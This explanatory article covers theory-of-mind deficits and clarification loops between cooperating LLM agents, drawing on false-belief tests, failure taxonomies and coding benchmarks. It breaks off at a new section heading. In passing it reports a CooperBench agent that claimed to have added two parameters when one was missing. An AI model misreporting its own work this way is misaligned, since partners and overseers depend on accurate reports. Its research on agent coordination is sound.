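# Theory-of-mind deficits and clarification loops between cooperating AI agents

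## What is theory of mind, and what would it mean for an AI agent to lack it?

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what another party knows, believes, wants or intends, and to use that to predict or choose actions. Psychologists first studied it in chimpanzees and young children. Researchers now apply the idea to AI agents because organisations have started to run them in pairs and teams, where each agent has to act on some estimate of what the others know and are about to do. A poor estimate can leave two agents duplicating work, waiting for each other, or stuck in a clarification loop, in which they exchange questions, answers and restatements about the same point without settling it.

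### Agents and teams of agents

An LLM agent is a large language model joined to software that lets it use tools, keep memory and act over many steps. The model only produces text. The software, which van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) call the harness in *Agentic Large Language Models*, writes the model's prompts, carries out the tool calls in its output, feeds back the results and repeats the cycle. In a multi-agent system, several agents exchange messages or share an environment while working on a task. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), a report from Gradient Institute in Australia, gives the example of a company whose HR agent processes a new employee and must coordinate with an IT agent that provides access and a finance agent that sets up payroll. Some systems have a central orchestrator that hands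 out the subtasks. In others, the agents deal with each other directly and none of them sees the whole task. Reid and colleagues think theory of mind matters most in this second kind of system.

### Where the idea comes from

Premack and Woodruff (1978) asked whether the chimpanzee has a theory of mind, meaning that it attributes mental states to itself and to others. They called this a "theory" because mental states are not directly observable and because inferences about them can be used to predict behaviour.

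They showed Sarah, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee, four short videotapes of a human actor struggling to reach bananas. The bananas were hanging from the ceiling, outside the cage, behind a box, or behind a box full of cement blocks. After each tape, Sarah chose between two photographs, one of which showed a solution. She chose correctly in 21 of 24 trials, and all three errors came on the problem with the cement blocks.

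Premack and Woodruff read this as a sign that Sarah thought the actor wanted the bananas and knew how to reach them. They conceded that the experiment could not settle the matter. Sarah might have recognised a familiar sequence of events and picked the picture that completed it, or picked what she would have done herself. *Chimpanzee minds* makes the general sceptical argument that a chimpanzee with no concept of a mental state can still learn the category "threat display", learn that charging and hitting tend to follow, and adjust its behaviour.

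Reid and colleagues raise much the same doubt about LLM agents. An agent may coordinate by reproducing common interaction patterns it has memorised, without modelling its particular partner. They expect such coordination to be fragile. The agent could look competent until it met a partner with unusual tools or unusual gaps in its knowledge.

### The false-belief test

A tester can distinguish theory of mind from a good grasp of the situation only when the other party's belief is false. When the belief is true, a subject can predict what the other party will do just by looking at the world. Bloom and German (2000) give this as the reason for testing with a false belief, where a correct prediction shows the subject understands that the mental state, not the state of the world, causes the action.

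Wimmer and Perner developed a task on this principle for children in 1983. Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith adapted it for children with autism in *Does the autistic child have a "theory of mind"?* (1985), and their version, the Sally-Anne test, became the standard one. Sally puts a ball in a basket and leaves. While she is gone, Anne moves the ball to a box. The experimenter then asks the child where Sally will look for the ball when she comes back.

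Sally will look in the basket. To say so, a child has to keep track of both where the ball is and where Sally last saw it, and then answer based on what Sally saw. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, younger children consistently name the place where the object really is, and children everywhere move from below-chance to above-chance answers, typically in the preschool years. A child who guessed between two places would be right about half the time, but the younger children are reliably wrong because they answer based on where the object really is.

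A wrong answer does not prove a lack of theory of mind, though, because following the story also requires memory and attention. The Transmitter's article *1985 paper on the theory of mind* describes a control that Debbie Zaitchik introduced in 1990. Sally takes a Polaroid photograph of the ball in the basket, Anne moves the ball, and the child has to say where the ball will be in the picture. The task has nearly the same structure but doesn't require reasoning about anyone's beliefs. If a child fails this task too, something other than a lack of theory of mind may explain the wrong answers.

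Similarly, an AI agent that answers wrongly about its partner may have lost the relevant message from its memory, or may have had the message and reasoned badly about it. Language models succeed on tests of this type, but *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2026) notes that their performance still depends on the wording of the task.

False belief is only one part of theory of mind. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science lists five kinds of understanding that preschoolers in North America and Europe acquire in a consistent order: that people can want different things, believe different things, not know something, believe something false, and feel one emotion while showing another. For cooperating agents, ignorance is probably the most common case. They often work under information asymmetry, where each holds different facts, views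 or tools, so an agent has to notice when its partner lacks something.

### Beliefs about beliefs

The Sally-Anne test involves a first-order belief, which is what A thinks B believes. A second-order belief is what A thinks B believes about what A, or a third party, believes. In a variant of the story that involves one, Sally watches through the window as Anne moves the ball, and Anne does not notice her. Sally now believes the ball is in the box, but Anne still expects her to look in the basket. A child who can say what Anne expects has formed a belief about Anne's belief about Sally's belief. Children usually can't do this until they are about six or seven. Premack and Woodruff remark that adults are not impressive at it either, and become uncomfortable after about four steps of embedding.

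Both orders occur in ordinary work between agents. Suppose a coding agent and a testing agent share a project. If the coder assumes the tester believes the service still runs on the old server, that is a first-order belief. If the coder assumes the tester believes the coder has already read the error log, that is a second-order belief. In the second case, a coder that has not read the log should ask for it, since the tester has no reason to send it.

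### What a deficit looks like in an agent

An agent's partner model is the set of assumptions it makes, explicitly or implicitly, about another agent's knowledge, goals, plans and expectations. Some agents write these assumptions down, but in most cases an observer can only infer them from what the agent says and does.

Reid and colleagues list deficient theory of mind as one of six ways in which multi-agent systems fail. They define it as occurring when agents "fail to incorporate correct assumptions about other agent's knowledge, goals or behaviours", and coordination breaks down as a result. The word "incorporate" lets the definition cover both an agent that never forms the right assumption and one that forms it but acts as if it had not.

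| State of the coder's partner model | Example |
|---|---|
| Missing | The coder writes "fixed, see my notes" and never considers whether the tester can open those notes. |
| Wrong | The coder assumes that the tester can log in to the database, but the tester has no password. |
| Out of date | The tester read the specification at turn 5, and at turn 9 the coder still explains it as if it were new. |
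| Unstable | The coder treats the tester as knowing the release date at turn 4, as not knowing it at turn 5 and as knowing it at turn 6, with no new information in between. |
| Right but unused | The coder answers correctly that the tester has not seen the specification, then tells it to "apply rule 3" without quoting the rule. |

An agent can model another's beliefs without using that model, so researchers distinguish literal theory of mind (correctly answering questions about another's beliefs) from functional theory of mind (acting well with a partner based on those beliefs).

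Instability has no close parallel in the Sally-Anne test and comes from the way LLM agents remember. In ordinary use, the model carries nothing over from one call to the next, so the harness has to supply the past as text. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical arrangement in OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework. On every turn, the software inserts files with the agent's persona, its operating instructions and a profile of its user into the model's input. It keeps longer-term memories in other files, and it prompts the agent to save what is important before compressing the older conversation. Under such an arrangement, the model has to rebuild its picture of a partner from text again and again. Reid and colleagues warn that agents may therefore be unstable in how they model their peers, as the model re-processes its memories and observations from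 one interaction to the next. Random sampling can add to this instability by making a model respond differently to identical input.

The warning is plausible, but Reid and colleagues present it only as a possibility and do not measure it. Mirsky and colleagues describe a similar weakness in agents that work with people. Such an agent may give a believable account of what someone intends but fail to keep it consistent or revise it when new evidence arrives. They ask that a partner model record whose belief each entry represents, what evidence supports it and whether it is still current. Outdated entries would be much easier to spot in such a model.

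One way to reveal an agent's model of its partner is to have the agent predict what the partner will do. Reid and colleagues illustrate this with an invented retailer. A sales agent forecasts a 300% surge in demand for retro game consoles. The inventory agent orders huge stocks on the basis of current prices, while the pricing agent raises prices by 250%, and demand collapses just as the consoles arrive. If each agent had to write a one-sentence forecast of the others' next moves before acting, the inventory agent might have written that the pricing agent would probably cut prices, and a monitor comparing forecasts with actions would have caught the mismatch. The check is useful but imperfect, because a wrong forecast may result from the partner's erratic behavior rather than a flaw in the agent's model.

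### What the partner expects

An agent can be right about what its partner knows and wants and still misjudge what its partner expects. Suppose the tester knows that the test suite takes an hour, wants to finish by evening, and expects the coder to announce when the new code is ready. The coder knows about the hour and the deadline. It finishes early but says nothing, because anyone can see the new code. The tester takes the silence to mean that the code is not ready, so it waits.

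These expectations are B's beliefs about what A will do, what A will say, or what A already knows, so A cannot find them by studying the task or listing the facts that B possesses. To represent an expectation about its own knowledge, A needs a second-order belief. Mirsky and colleagues separate expectations from knowledge and objectives, and stress that all three change during an interaction. They write about human partners, but the point also applies to artificial ones, because an agent's expectations also depend on its instructions and on the interaction so far.

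### Common ground and grounding

A partner model belongs to one agent, whereas common ground is what the parties to a conversation take to be shared between them and rely on in what they say next. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics* gives the example "She did it", which makes little sense unless speaker and hearer have already settled who "she" is and what "it" was.

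Grounding is the exchange by which people reach a mutual belief that the listener has understood the speaker. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in communication*, observe that understanding is never perfect, so people aim for a degree "sufficient for current purposes". Someone who asks a question must therefore also establish that the listener has understood it. Brennan, in *The Grounding Problem in Conversations With and Through Computers*, adds that speakers need more evidence of understanding when more is at stake. Someone arranging to meet a friend will want firmer confirmation if they hate being stood up in public.

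In another invented case from Reid and colleagues, two agents skip this step. An agent that manages a power grid reports that a substation is "now stable". The agent means that the danger of a cascading failure has passed, although the equipment is still too fragile for a full load. The agent that writes public announcements takes "stable" to mean "repaired" and tells residents to use power as normal. The surge in demand causes another blackout. Each agent assumes, without checking, that the other understands the word the same way.

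Reid and colleagues classify this case as a communication failure, which they distinguish from deficient theory of mind. Yet they also say that an agent without theory of mind may not anticipate how others will interpret its actions, and that description fits the grid agent fairly well. The boundary between the two categories is unclear, so any count of how often deficient theory of mind causes failures will depend partly on where the researcher draws it.

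### Can a program have beliefs?

Saying that a large language model "believes" something about its partner, or "expects" something of it, is open to objection. The model is a network trained to predict the next piece of text, and these words seem to credit it with an inner life, for which text prediction is no evidence. They can also mislead in practice. People who read that an agent "knows" its partner has the file will assume that it goes on knowing this until something changes, as a colleague would.

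The usual reply is that mental words serve as shorthand for behaviour. It goes back to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which means predicting a system's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Coyne (2023), in *Intentional systems*, quotes Dennett's early statement of the position. There Dennett claims only that "one can explain and predict their behavior by ascribing beliefs and desires to them", not that such systems really have beliefs. He adds that, for a computer, the predictions are the same if one speaks of its information store and goal specifications instead. He later held that any system whose behaviour this strategy predicts well is a believer in the full sense, but the reply does not depend on that stronger claim.

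Researchers who study agents tend to use mental terms in a modest sense. When Reid and colleagues write that agents "plan", they mean that the model produces outputs people would associate with planning in a human, and they say they are not suggesting human-like cognition. Shapira and colleagues write that an agent "believed" it had deleted a secret, and explain that such words refer only to observable behaviour and to what the agent reports about itself.

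The reply works for most of what theory of mind has to describe in an agent. Even the unused partner model can be described in terms of behaviour, because the agent gives one answer when asked about its partner and acts in a way that does not fit that answer. The reply works least well for the unstable case. Ascribing a belief to a system helps with prediction only if the system behaves for a while as though it held that belief. When the coder treats the tester as informed at one turn and as ignorant at the next, no single belief predicts what the coder will do, and Dennett's other vocabulary is the better guide. It is then more useful to ask which text about the tester was in the model's input at each turn.

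## What goes wrong when one agent misjudges what another knows or expects?

An agent's wrong model of its partner does harm only when it changes what the agent says or does. The agent may then withhold a fact its partner needs, assume the partner knows something it doesn't, ask a question of an agent that can't answer it, plan around a wrong prediction of the partner's next move, or break a promise the partner relies on. Recorded runs contain failures that look like most of these, but it is much harder to tell how many of them come from a wrong model of the partner.

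### The forms of failure

Agents often withhold information simply by not mentioning it. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan et al., 2025) describes a run in which a phone agent did not tell its supervisor agent what format a login service required for usernames. The supervisor did not ask, and the task failed after repeated failed logins. Nothing suggests that the phone agent had a reason to hide the requirement, but to pass it on, it had to notice that the supervisor might not have seen it.

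An agent can also send many messages and still assume too much about what its partner knows. In *CooperBench*, Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had pairs of coding agents add different features to the same program. In one run, each agent had to add a setting to the same function in Jinja, a template engine. They exchanged ten messages totaling more than 3,000 words, nearly all about which lines each would edit. One agent mentioned that its setting, which controls case sensitivity, should be off by default. It never checked that its partner had understood this, and the partner later reported the default as on. Khatua and colleagues think a single message with the exact line of code would have prevented the failure.

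With three or more agents, an agent must also work out whom to ask. Suppose a coder needs the password to a test database, and only the deployment agent has it. If the coder asks the tester, it may get a guess or wait for a reply that never comes. The coder is right that someone on the team knows the password but wrong about which agent does.

An agent can also wrongly forecast what its partner plans to do. The Gradient Institute gives a hypothetical example of a retailer whose inventory agent buys consoles without foreseeing the pricing agent's next move. CooperBench has real cases. In one, an agent announced that it would change a particular file and call a function its partner was writing. The partner replied with the place where it would insert its own code. Although both had stated their plans, the first agent worked as if the partner's code would not exist, and the merge failed. In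 another run, an agent said it had renamed a function and changed it to handle several files at once. Its partner replied that it would continue from the state it could see, which was its own copy with the old function. This is a little like the younger children in the Sally-Anne test, who answer from what they can see.

Broken commitments look similar from outside but can have a different cause. In another CooperBench run, an agent promised to add two parameters to some code and later reported that both were in place. After the merge, one was missing and the tests failed. The partner could not see the other agent's copy of the code, so it had little choice but to trust the report. An agent can misreport its own work without misjudging what its partner knows or expects, and this one may have understood that its partner was relying on it.

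### A password and an access token

A failure discussed in *ToMAS* (Ishfaq and Melo, 2026) shows how hard these cases are to classify. In AppWorld, a supervisor agent works with agents that handle particular apps. The Spotify agent asks the supervisor for an account password, but it needs an access token, a code that lets a program act on an account without sending the password each time. Ishfaq and Melo turn the episode into a test question about which credential the Spotify agent requires and what the supervisor should provide instead. Their reference answer is the token, and they blame the supervisor for not considering what the Spotify agent needs.

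If the Spotify agent asks for a password when it needs a token, a supervisor that takes the request literally will hand over the password. The agent still can't proceed, so it may ask again, and to the supervisor this will look like a request it has already met. A better supervisor would ask what the agent is trying to do, see that the request doesn't match the goal, and supply the token or explain how to get one.

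But perhaps neither agent knew that the service works with tokens. A supervisor with a perfect model of its partner would then know that the Spotify agent believes it needs a password, but still couldn't correct it. The supervisor needs both an estimate of what its partner is trying to get and some knowledge of how Spotify's interface works, and an observer can't tell from the failure alone which was missing. The test question has the same weakness, because a model that has read the interface's documentation could answer most of it without considering the Spotify agent's beliefs.

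### What the traces contain

The best-known attempt to count failures between agents is MAST, a taxonomy by Cemri and colleagues. They collected traces, the full logs of runs, from seven multi-agent frameworks on more than 200 tasks. Six expert annotators read traces and derived the categories from the failures they found. They compared labels and revised the definitions until they agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88 (a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, where 1 is perfect). A language model then applied the definitions to more traces.

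MAST has 14 failure modes in three groups: faults in how the system was specified, inter-agent misalignment, and faults in checking the finished work. Inter-agent misalignment has six modes.

| Mode of inter-agent misalignment | What happens | Share of all labelled failures |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning-action mismatch | An agent's action does not fit its own stated reasoning | 13.98% |
| Failure to ask for clarification | An agent goes ahead with unclear or incomplete information | 11.65% |
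| Task derailment | The work drifts away from its goal | 7.15% |
| Conversation reset | The dialogue restarts for no good reason and loses its progress | 2.33% |
| Information withholding | An agent does not pass on something that others need | 1.66% |
| Ignored input | An agent disregards what another has told it | 0.17% |

These figures come from the early edition of the paper and together make up about 37% of the failures. The percentages for all 14 modes add up to 100%, so each is a share of the labels, not the proportion of runs in which that mode occurred.

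The inter-agent misalignment category in the table also covers more than theory-of-mind failures. The largest mode, reasoning-action mismatch, could occur in an agent working alone, and a conversation reset may well be a memory or software fault. An agent's model of its partner matters most directly in three modes: failing to ask for clarification, withholding information and ignoring another agent's input. Together these make up about 13.5% of all labelled failures. Nearly all of them are failures to ask, which may happen because the agent hasn't noticed that the task is unclear.

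The models are also old. The public MAST dataset, which has since grown to 1,642 traces, includes runs with GPT-4o, released in 2024, and CodeLlama, released in 2023. Newer models may make fewer of these mistakes, or make them in different proportions.

*Debates on a shared question.* Pitre, Hou and colleagues give a more recent and much larger count in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (October 2026). Teams of three, five or seven agents worked on programming tasks and on questions in fields including medicine, finance and ethics. Typically, each agent answered alone in the first round, then saw the others' answers, explanations and stated confidence in later rounds and could revise its own answer. The agents ran on open-weight models, which anyone can download, ranging from the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 to GPT-OSS-120B. Of 7,300 task runs, 3,543 ended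 with a wrong result, and Pitre and colleagues studied the 3,211 of those that went beyond one round.

Agents interpreted the task, the terms or the desired answer differently from one another in 98 of these traces, or about 3%. Poor information sharing was rarer, accounting for at most 35 of the 484 communication-failure labels. By contrast, agents failed to recover from an error or a disagreement in 94.9% of the traces, and made a faulty group decision, such as settling on an answer too early, in 83.4%. A trace could have several labels, so these percentages overlap.

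We can't conclude from these debates that agents rarely misjudge each other, because in most of them every agent had the same question and the protocol showed each one what the others thought, which left little information to withhold. Some runs did give agents different roles or different access to evidence, but some of the resulting problems fall under other labels in the taxonomy. One label, for roles, permissions or division of labour that led to missing information or poor coordination, applies to 393 traces, about 12%. It would probably cover an agent that did not know whom to ask. Another, for tool results or evidence that agents ignored or did not share, applies to 300. Pitre and colleagues also caution that their corpus does not fully capture software teams or agents that interact through files and memory.

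Unlike most failure counts, the study also looked for errors in successful runs. Pitre and colleagues took 500 debates that ended correctly and had a language model list the errors in each without knowing the outcome. It found at least one error in 91.2% of them, so an error in a failed run may not be what made it fail. The clearest difference was how often agents stuck to a wrong framing after a correction or an alternative had come up, which happened in 60% of failed debates and 8% of successful ones. Agents recovered more easily from some other errors, including interpretation mismatches.

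Another 834 of the failed traces, about 26%, are labeled as having answers that kept switching or splitting from round to round. The label describes only the group's answers, so it doesn't show that the agents' understanding of each other also oscillated. Agents can swap answers while fully understanding each other's arguments.

### Alone and in pairs

CooperBench comes closer to a situation where an agent's model of its partner should matter, because the two agents have different information. Its 652 tasks come from 12 open-source libraries. Each task has two compatible features that tend to touch the same code. In 77.3% of the tasks, the reference solutions for the two features conflict, so agents that ignore each other risk writing conflicting code.

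Each agent sees only the description of its own feature. It works on its own copy of the code and can send its partner messages in plain English at any time. The software inserts each message into the recipient's next prompt. When both agents have finished, the evaluation merges their changes and runs the tests for both features, and the pair succeeds only if every test passes. In the solo condition, one agent works on both features.

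| Model | Tasks solved alone, of 652 | Tasks solved in a pair, of 652 | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 315 (48%) | 183 (28%) | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 307 (47%) | 168 (26%) | 45% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 236 (36%) | 91 (14%) | 61% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 141 (22%) | 87 (13%) | 38% |
| Qwen3-30B | 41 (6%) | 30 (5%) | 27% |

Khatua and colleagues give the loss as 30%, 41% and about 50%, partly because they measure it in different ways. Pooled over the five models, pairs solved 46% fewer tasks by raw count. In a test of only 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. All five models date from 2025, so the figures describe agents about a year old.

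Weak coding can't explain the gap on its own, because the same model does the same work in both conditions. Misjudging a partner doesn't explain all of it either. The solo agent has both descriptions and can run the combined program before it finishes, while the paired agents can't see the combined program until it is too late to change it. Even agents that judged their partners very accurately would probably do somewhat worse under those conditions.

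A shortage of messages doesn't explain it either. Agents spent up to 20% of their steps on communication, but pairs that could message each other did no better, within statistical error, than pairs that couldn't. Messaging did reduce merge conflicts. The agents were reasonably good at agreeing on who would edit which lines, but much worse at agreeing on what the code should do, as in the Jinja run. Runs without conflicts had about two planning messages for every question, compared with 1.3 in runs with conflicts. Khatua and colleagues interpret the extra questions as a symptom of trouble that had already started.

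In a manual review of 50 failed runs, 42% were attributed to wrong expectations, meaning that one agent had clearly said what it was doing and the other still acted as if it weren't. Another 32% were attributed to broken commitments, and 26% to breakdowns in communication, such as a direct question that got no answer.

The 42% figure is the closest this literature comes to estimating how often a joint task fails because one agent misjudges its partner, but the estimate is shaky. It represents 21 of 50 runs, and even if those runs were a random sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 29% to 56%. Khatua and colleagues checked their labels for visible symptoms, such as duplicated work, against human judgement and found 96% agreement. They report no similar check of their labels for causes, which are harder to judge.

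### How much of this is theory of mind?

Ishfaq and Melo approached the question by going back to the MAST dataset. They took traces with a label for inter-agent misalignment and asked which ones they could turn into a test question about what a partner knew or intended. A trace qualified only if it met four criteria:

1. Some agent has a role, a state of knowledge, a belief or an intention that a reader can identify.
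2. Another agent acts without correctly taking account of it.
3. The trace holds enough evidence to identify a better-coordinated action.
4. A reader can construct a reasonably clear question and answer from it.

They excluded 258 traces from the AG2 framework before this stage. For the mathematics tasks in those traces, AG2 pairs an assistant with a second "agent" that only executes the assistant's code. Their interaction can still go wrong, but the second agent has no beliefs or plans for the assistant to misjudge.

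Ishfaq and Melo then coded 242 traces from other frameworks. Only 39 became clean items, while 146 were not convertible. A further 36 were structural mismatches, which, like the AG2 cases, had no partner state to misjudge. The remaining 21 were ambiguous because several readings fitted equally well or another cause was mixed in. All 13 traces from ChatDev, a framework modelled on a software company, were among these. In one, the task called for a command-line program, but the programmer agent drifted towards a graphical one. It may have lost track of what its colleagues wanted, but the framework had also set an option for graphical design.

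The 39 clean items are 16% of 242, but this percentage is too low as an estimate of how common theory-of-mind failures are among coordination failures. The criteria select only cases that a reader can isolate, so they exclude traces where an agent misjudges its partner but there is no clear evidence of a better action.

The count could also be too high because even a clean item can have a different cause, as the Spotify case suggests. In Ishfaq and Melo's other published example, a coder agent writes a schedule for cron, a program that starts jobs at set times, and puts "HH:MM" in a field that accepts only a whole number from 0 to 23. A tester agent checks how the schedule behaves without first checking the format. A tester that knew cron well would have caught the mistake without considering what the coder believed, although one can also describe the error as a failure to notice the coder's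 false belief.

The figure also depends heavily on which traces are in the sample. MetaGPT, another framework that imitates a software company, supplied 217 of the 242 traces. Within MetaGPT, 28 of 53 traces from GPT-4o were clean, compared with 4 of 47 from Claude and none of 86 from CodeLlama. Ishfaq and Melo warn against concluding that GPT-4o is the worst at modelling its partners or CodeLlama the best. Many CodeLlama traces consisted of repeated prompts or repetitive questions and answers, with no identifiable partner state. Adding back the 258 excluded AG2 traces lowers the clean share from 16% to under 8%.

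The coding may be less reliable than its kappa of 0.92 suggests. Two annotators, the first author and the supervisor, agreed on 17 of 18 trial traces, but eight of the 18 were AG2 cases, which are easy to recognise. They agreed on nine of the other ten, which is still good, but the sample is very small.

To estimate how many failures were caused by an agent's wrong assumptions about its partner, researchers would need to rerun the failed tasks with those assumptions corrected and everything else the same, then count how many succeed. Sorting old traces can't provide that estimate.

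### Other things that could go wrong

Cemri and colleagues suggest that part of inter-agent misalignment reflects weak theory of mind, in that agents fail to model what others need to know. They also warn that the same behaviour can have different causes. When a fact is missing from an agent's work, its partner may never have sent it, the agent may have ignored it, or it may have dropped out of the agent's context.

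Lost context is a serious alternative explanation for failures in long runs. MAST has a separate category for loss of conversation history, which accounts for 3.33% of the labelled failures, but annotators can assign it only when the loss is visible in the trace. CooperBench reduces the problem by putting each message into the recipient's next prompt. But an agent there can take up to 100 actions, and nobody has measured whether a message from step 10 still influences it at step 60. Some of the failures that Khatua and colleagues attribute to wrong expectations may therefore come from lost context.

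**Protocol faults** have the firmest evidence of the four rival explanations, at least for MAST's traces. The 258 AG2 cases and the 36 structural mismatches are failures between components that did not involve misjudging what a partner knew or expected, so better theory of mind would not have prevented them. A change to the software might have.

In CooperBench, an agent can't see its partner's copy of the code, so it has to rely on claims it can't check. Khatua and colleagues hypothesize, but did not test, that developers train models to be wary of such claims, which makes sense when a user may be trying to mislead them. If this is right, some agents understood what their partner said but declined to rely on it. That would be a problem of trust, made worse by a protocol that gives agents no way to verify what their partners tell them.

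**Weak reasoning** can spoil a plan even when an agent knows what its partner is doing. One CooperBench agent rewrote a whole class and said the merge should combine both agents' changes cleanly. The merge reported no conflicts, but the partner's functions had vanished. The agent had taken its partner's work into account but misunderstood how merging works. Ishfaq and Melo also cite Silo-Bench, a 2026 benchmark in which agents exchanged messages successfully but often failed to combine the scattered information.

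By contrast, in the debates that Pitre and colleagues studied, reasoning errors were equally common in successful and failed debates, appearing in about 35% of each. This is only weak evidence about CooperBench, where a single undetected error can fail the tests and the agents have no later round in which to fix it.

**Unwillingness to help** is the hardest to see. An agent may know exactly what information its partner lacks and still not send it. Ishfaq and Melo point to a 2026 study by Yadav, Black and Sourbut, who found that capable models can coordinate poorly even when they lose nothing by helping. In a trace, this would look just like the phone agent that never mentioned the username format. One way to investigate would be to ask the agent separately what its partner doesn't know. A correct answer would show that it knew and didn't act on it, while a wrong one would mean the failure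 could be explained without unwillingness. None of the failure counts here includes such a check, so we can't tell from them how common unwillingness is.

### An attempt to train it away

If training agents to reason about their partners made these failures rarer, that would be better evidence than labelling. Ishfaq and Melo took a first step by training a small model, Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters, on their 39 clean items. They used GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to the same question and strengthens those that score better than the rest. An answer earned a reward if its wording overlapped enough with the reference answer. For comparison, they trained a second version on 39 theory-of-mind questions from an existing set about cooperative games, and they kept an untrained copy.

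Ishfaq and Melo tested all versions on 28 new items. Every version passed the same two, with identical answers, because the learning rate was so low that training barely changed the model. The largest change to any weight was about 0.000007. They say the run provides no evidence for or against a training effect.

A higher learning rate alone would not have settled the matter. Of the 39 training items, 36 came from MetaGPT's programming work, whereas the test items came from general research tasks in another framework, so a model could have learned something real and failed to transfer it. The two answers that passed did so because they shared enough words with the reference, and nobody checked whether they got the partner's state right. The test also consisted of questions about old traces, with no agents working together, so even a large improvement would not have shown whether agents would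 coordinate any better.

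## Why can two agents keep clarifying and still not agree?

An agent that has misjudged what its partner knows can usually ask, and a single question and answer is often enough to correct the mistake. But some exchanges leave both agents' interpretations unchanged, and others change them without making them match.

Suppose a coding agent writes a function that returns how long a program should wait for a server before giving up. The function returns 30, and the coding agent means 30 seconds. A testing agent reads the number as 30 milliseconds, so its tests time out almost immediately and fail.

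### Answers that repeat the problem, questions that hide it

A tester agent asks a coder agent whether a function returns the wait time in the standard unit, and the coder says it does. The coder works mostly in Python, where the usual sleep function takes seconds, while the tester works in JavaScript, where the usual timer takes milliseconds. Each agent can take the reply to mean the unit it already had in mind, so the tests fail again and the tester asks again. The coder's answer is true, but repeating it doesn't help because it doesn't name the unit.

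To do better, the coder has to consider that the tester may attach a different meaning to "standard", and then change the wording. Clark and Brennan illustrate this kind of repair with a Marx Brothers joke. Miss Dimple asks Chico where she can get a hold of him, and he warns her that he is very ticklish. His answer shows her how he took the question, so she asks where he lives instead. (He lives with his brother.)

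A vague question causes a different problem, because the coder has to guess what the tester wants to know. Suppose the tester writes only "Can you clarify what the function returns?" The tester might be unsure about the unit, the type of number, the default value or what happens when the server is missing. The coder replies that the function returns a whole number, which is true but doesn't address what the tester was unsure about. If the coder covers the four points in random order without repeating any, it will need 2.5 answers on average to reach the right one. If it forgets which points it has covered and picks at random each time, it will need four on average.

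People often ask more specific questions. In a recorded conversation that Clark and Brennan analyse, Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car, and she replies "have a car?" Alan can tell from her question which part she missed, and he only needs to say "yeah" to clear it up. The tester could similarly ask, "I am reading 30 as milliseconds. Is that right?" But it can do so only if it notices that it has assumed a unit.

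### A premature "understood"

Suppose the coder explains that the function returns seconds. The tester replies "Understood" but keeps treating the result as milliseconds. When the tests fail again twenty steps later, the coder has a reason to look for the fault elsewhere, because the tester has already said it understood the unit.

An acknowledgement such as "uh huh" shows only that listeners think they have understood. Clark and Brennan regard a relevant next turn as excellent evidence of understanding, because an inappropriate one reveals a misunderstanding. If the tester had replied "Then I will set my timer to 30,000", the coder could have checked the conversion.

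Language models can also reach agreement without understanding each other. *Mind or Message?* (2026) describes 160 negotiations between LLM agents in a simulation where the researchers knew each side's true preferences. The agents almost always reached a deal, but they lost 20.5% of the available joint value. In 76.6% of the deals, they missed the issue on which their interests were perfectly aligned. They were also better at predicting their partner's stated beliefs than at working out the hidden facts behind those beliefs. Negotiators have some reason to be guarded, so two agents with a shared goal may do better, but conflicting interests don't easily explain why these agents missed the issue on which they wanted the same thing.

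### Old readings that survive the correction

A model can also accept a correction and still produce work shaped by its earlier reading. *Clarification Is Not Correction* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants help with a memo for "tomorrow's review". The assistant assumes the review is a board meeting. The user explains that it is an engineering postmortem, a meeting about why a product launch failed. The assistant adds the causes of the failure but keeps the upbeat tone it chose for the board.

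Lin and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash on short dialogues in which the user made an ambiguous request and later clarified it. These included 290 generated tasks in writing, planning and coding. In one comparison, they gave the models equivalent information in different orders. Pro succeeded in 50.0% of tasks when the clarification came first and 42.8% when the ambiguous request came first. Flash's success rate fell from 55.4% to 45.7%. Forgetting is an unlikely explanation, because the clarification was short, explicit and recent.

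The results differed widely between kinds of task:

| Task | Success after an ambiguous start | Model acknowledged the correction | Model revised its work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 69.3% | 84.0% | 94.3% |
| Planning | 37.5% | 96.4% | 93.3% |
| Coding | 24.4% | 93.5% | 86.4% |

In writing tasks, the models revised more often than they acknowledged, but the reverse was true in coding, where traces of the old reading were about twice as strong. Lin and colleagues suggest that an early assumption gets built into a program's interfaces and data formats, where a local edit can't remove it. But the models usually did revise their code, so surviving assumptions probably explain only some of the failures.

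In the running example, the coder might reply "Understood, milliseconds", rename its variable `wait_ms` and still return 30. The tester sees that the value makes no sense and asks again. The coder believes it has already made the change and says so.

If the model is patching old work, telling it to start again should help. Lin and colleagues instructed the model to discard its earlier assumptions and rebuild from the clarified request. Success rose from 17.5% to 27.5%, and the measured traces of the old interpretation disappeared. This supports their explanation, but their intervention and validation trials totaled only 200, so the ten-point gain may come from only a few runs.

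Compressed memory may make the problem worse. When Lin and colleagues had a model summarise dialogues that were still ambiguous, 62.5% of the summaries presented the matter as settled. Models given summaries instead of the full history succeeded slightly more often, but also kept more traces of the old reading. An agent whose harness compresses older messages could therefore lose the record that it was only guessing about the unit.

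The study is limited evidence about two agents because its dialogues were between a user and an assistant. Its other limits are that both models date from 2025 and that Gemini 2.5 Pro also judged the answers. Lin and colleagues also do not rule out that part of the effect is a general sensitivity to the order of information.

An agent may have trouble rejecting a wrong interpretation that appears in its own reasoning. According to *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026), models more often identify and reject a wrong claim when it is labelled as coming from outside than when the same words appear in their own thoughts. Even when they don't reject the claim, they often work out the right answer silently. An agent could therefore use the right answer in one turn but leave the wrong claim in its context, where it might rely on it later.

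### When both agents give way

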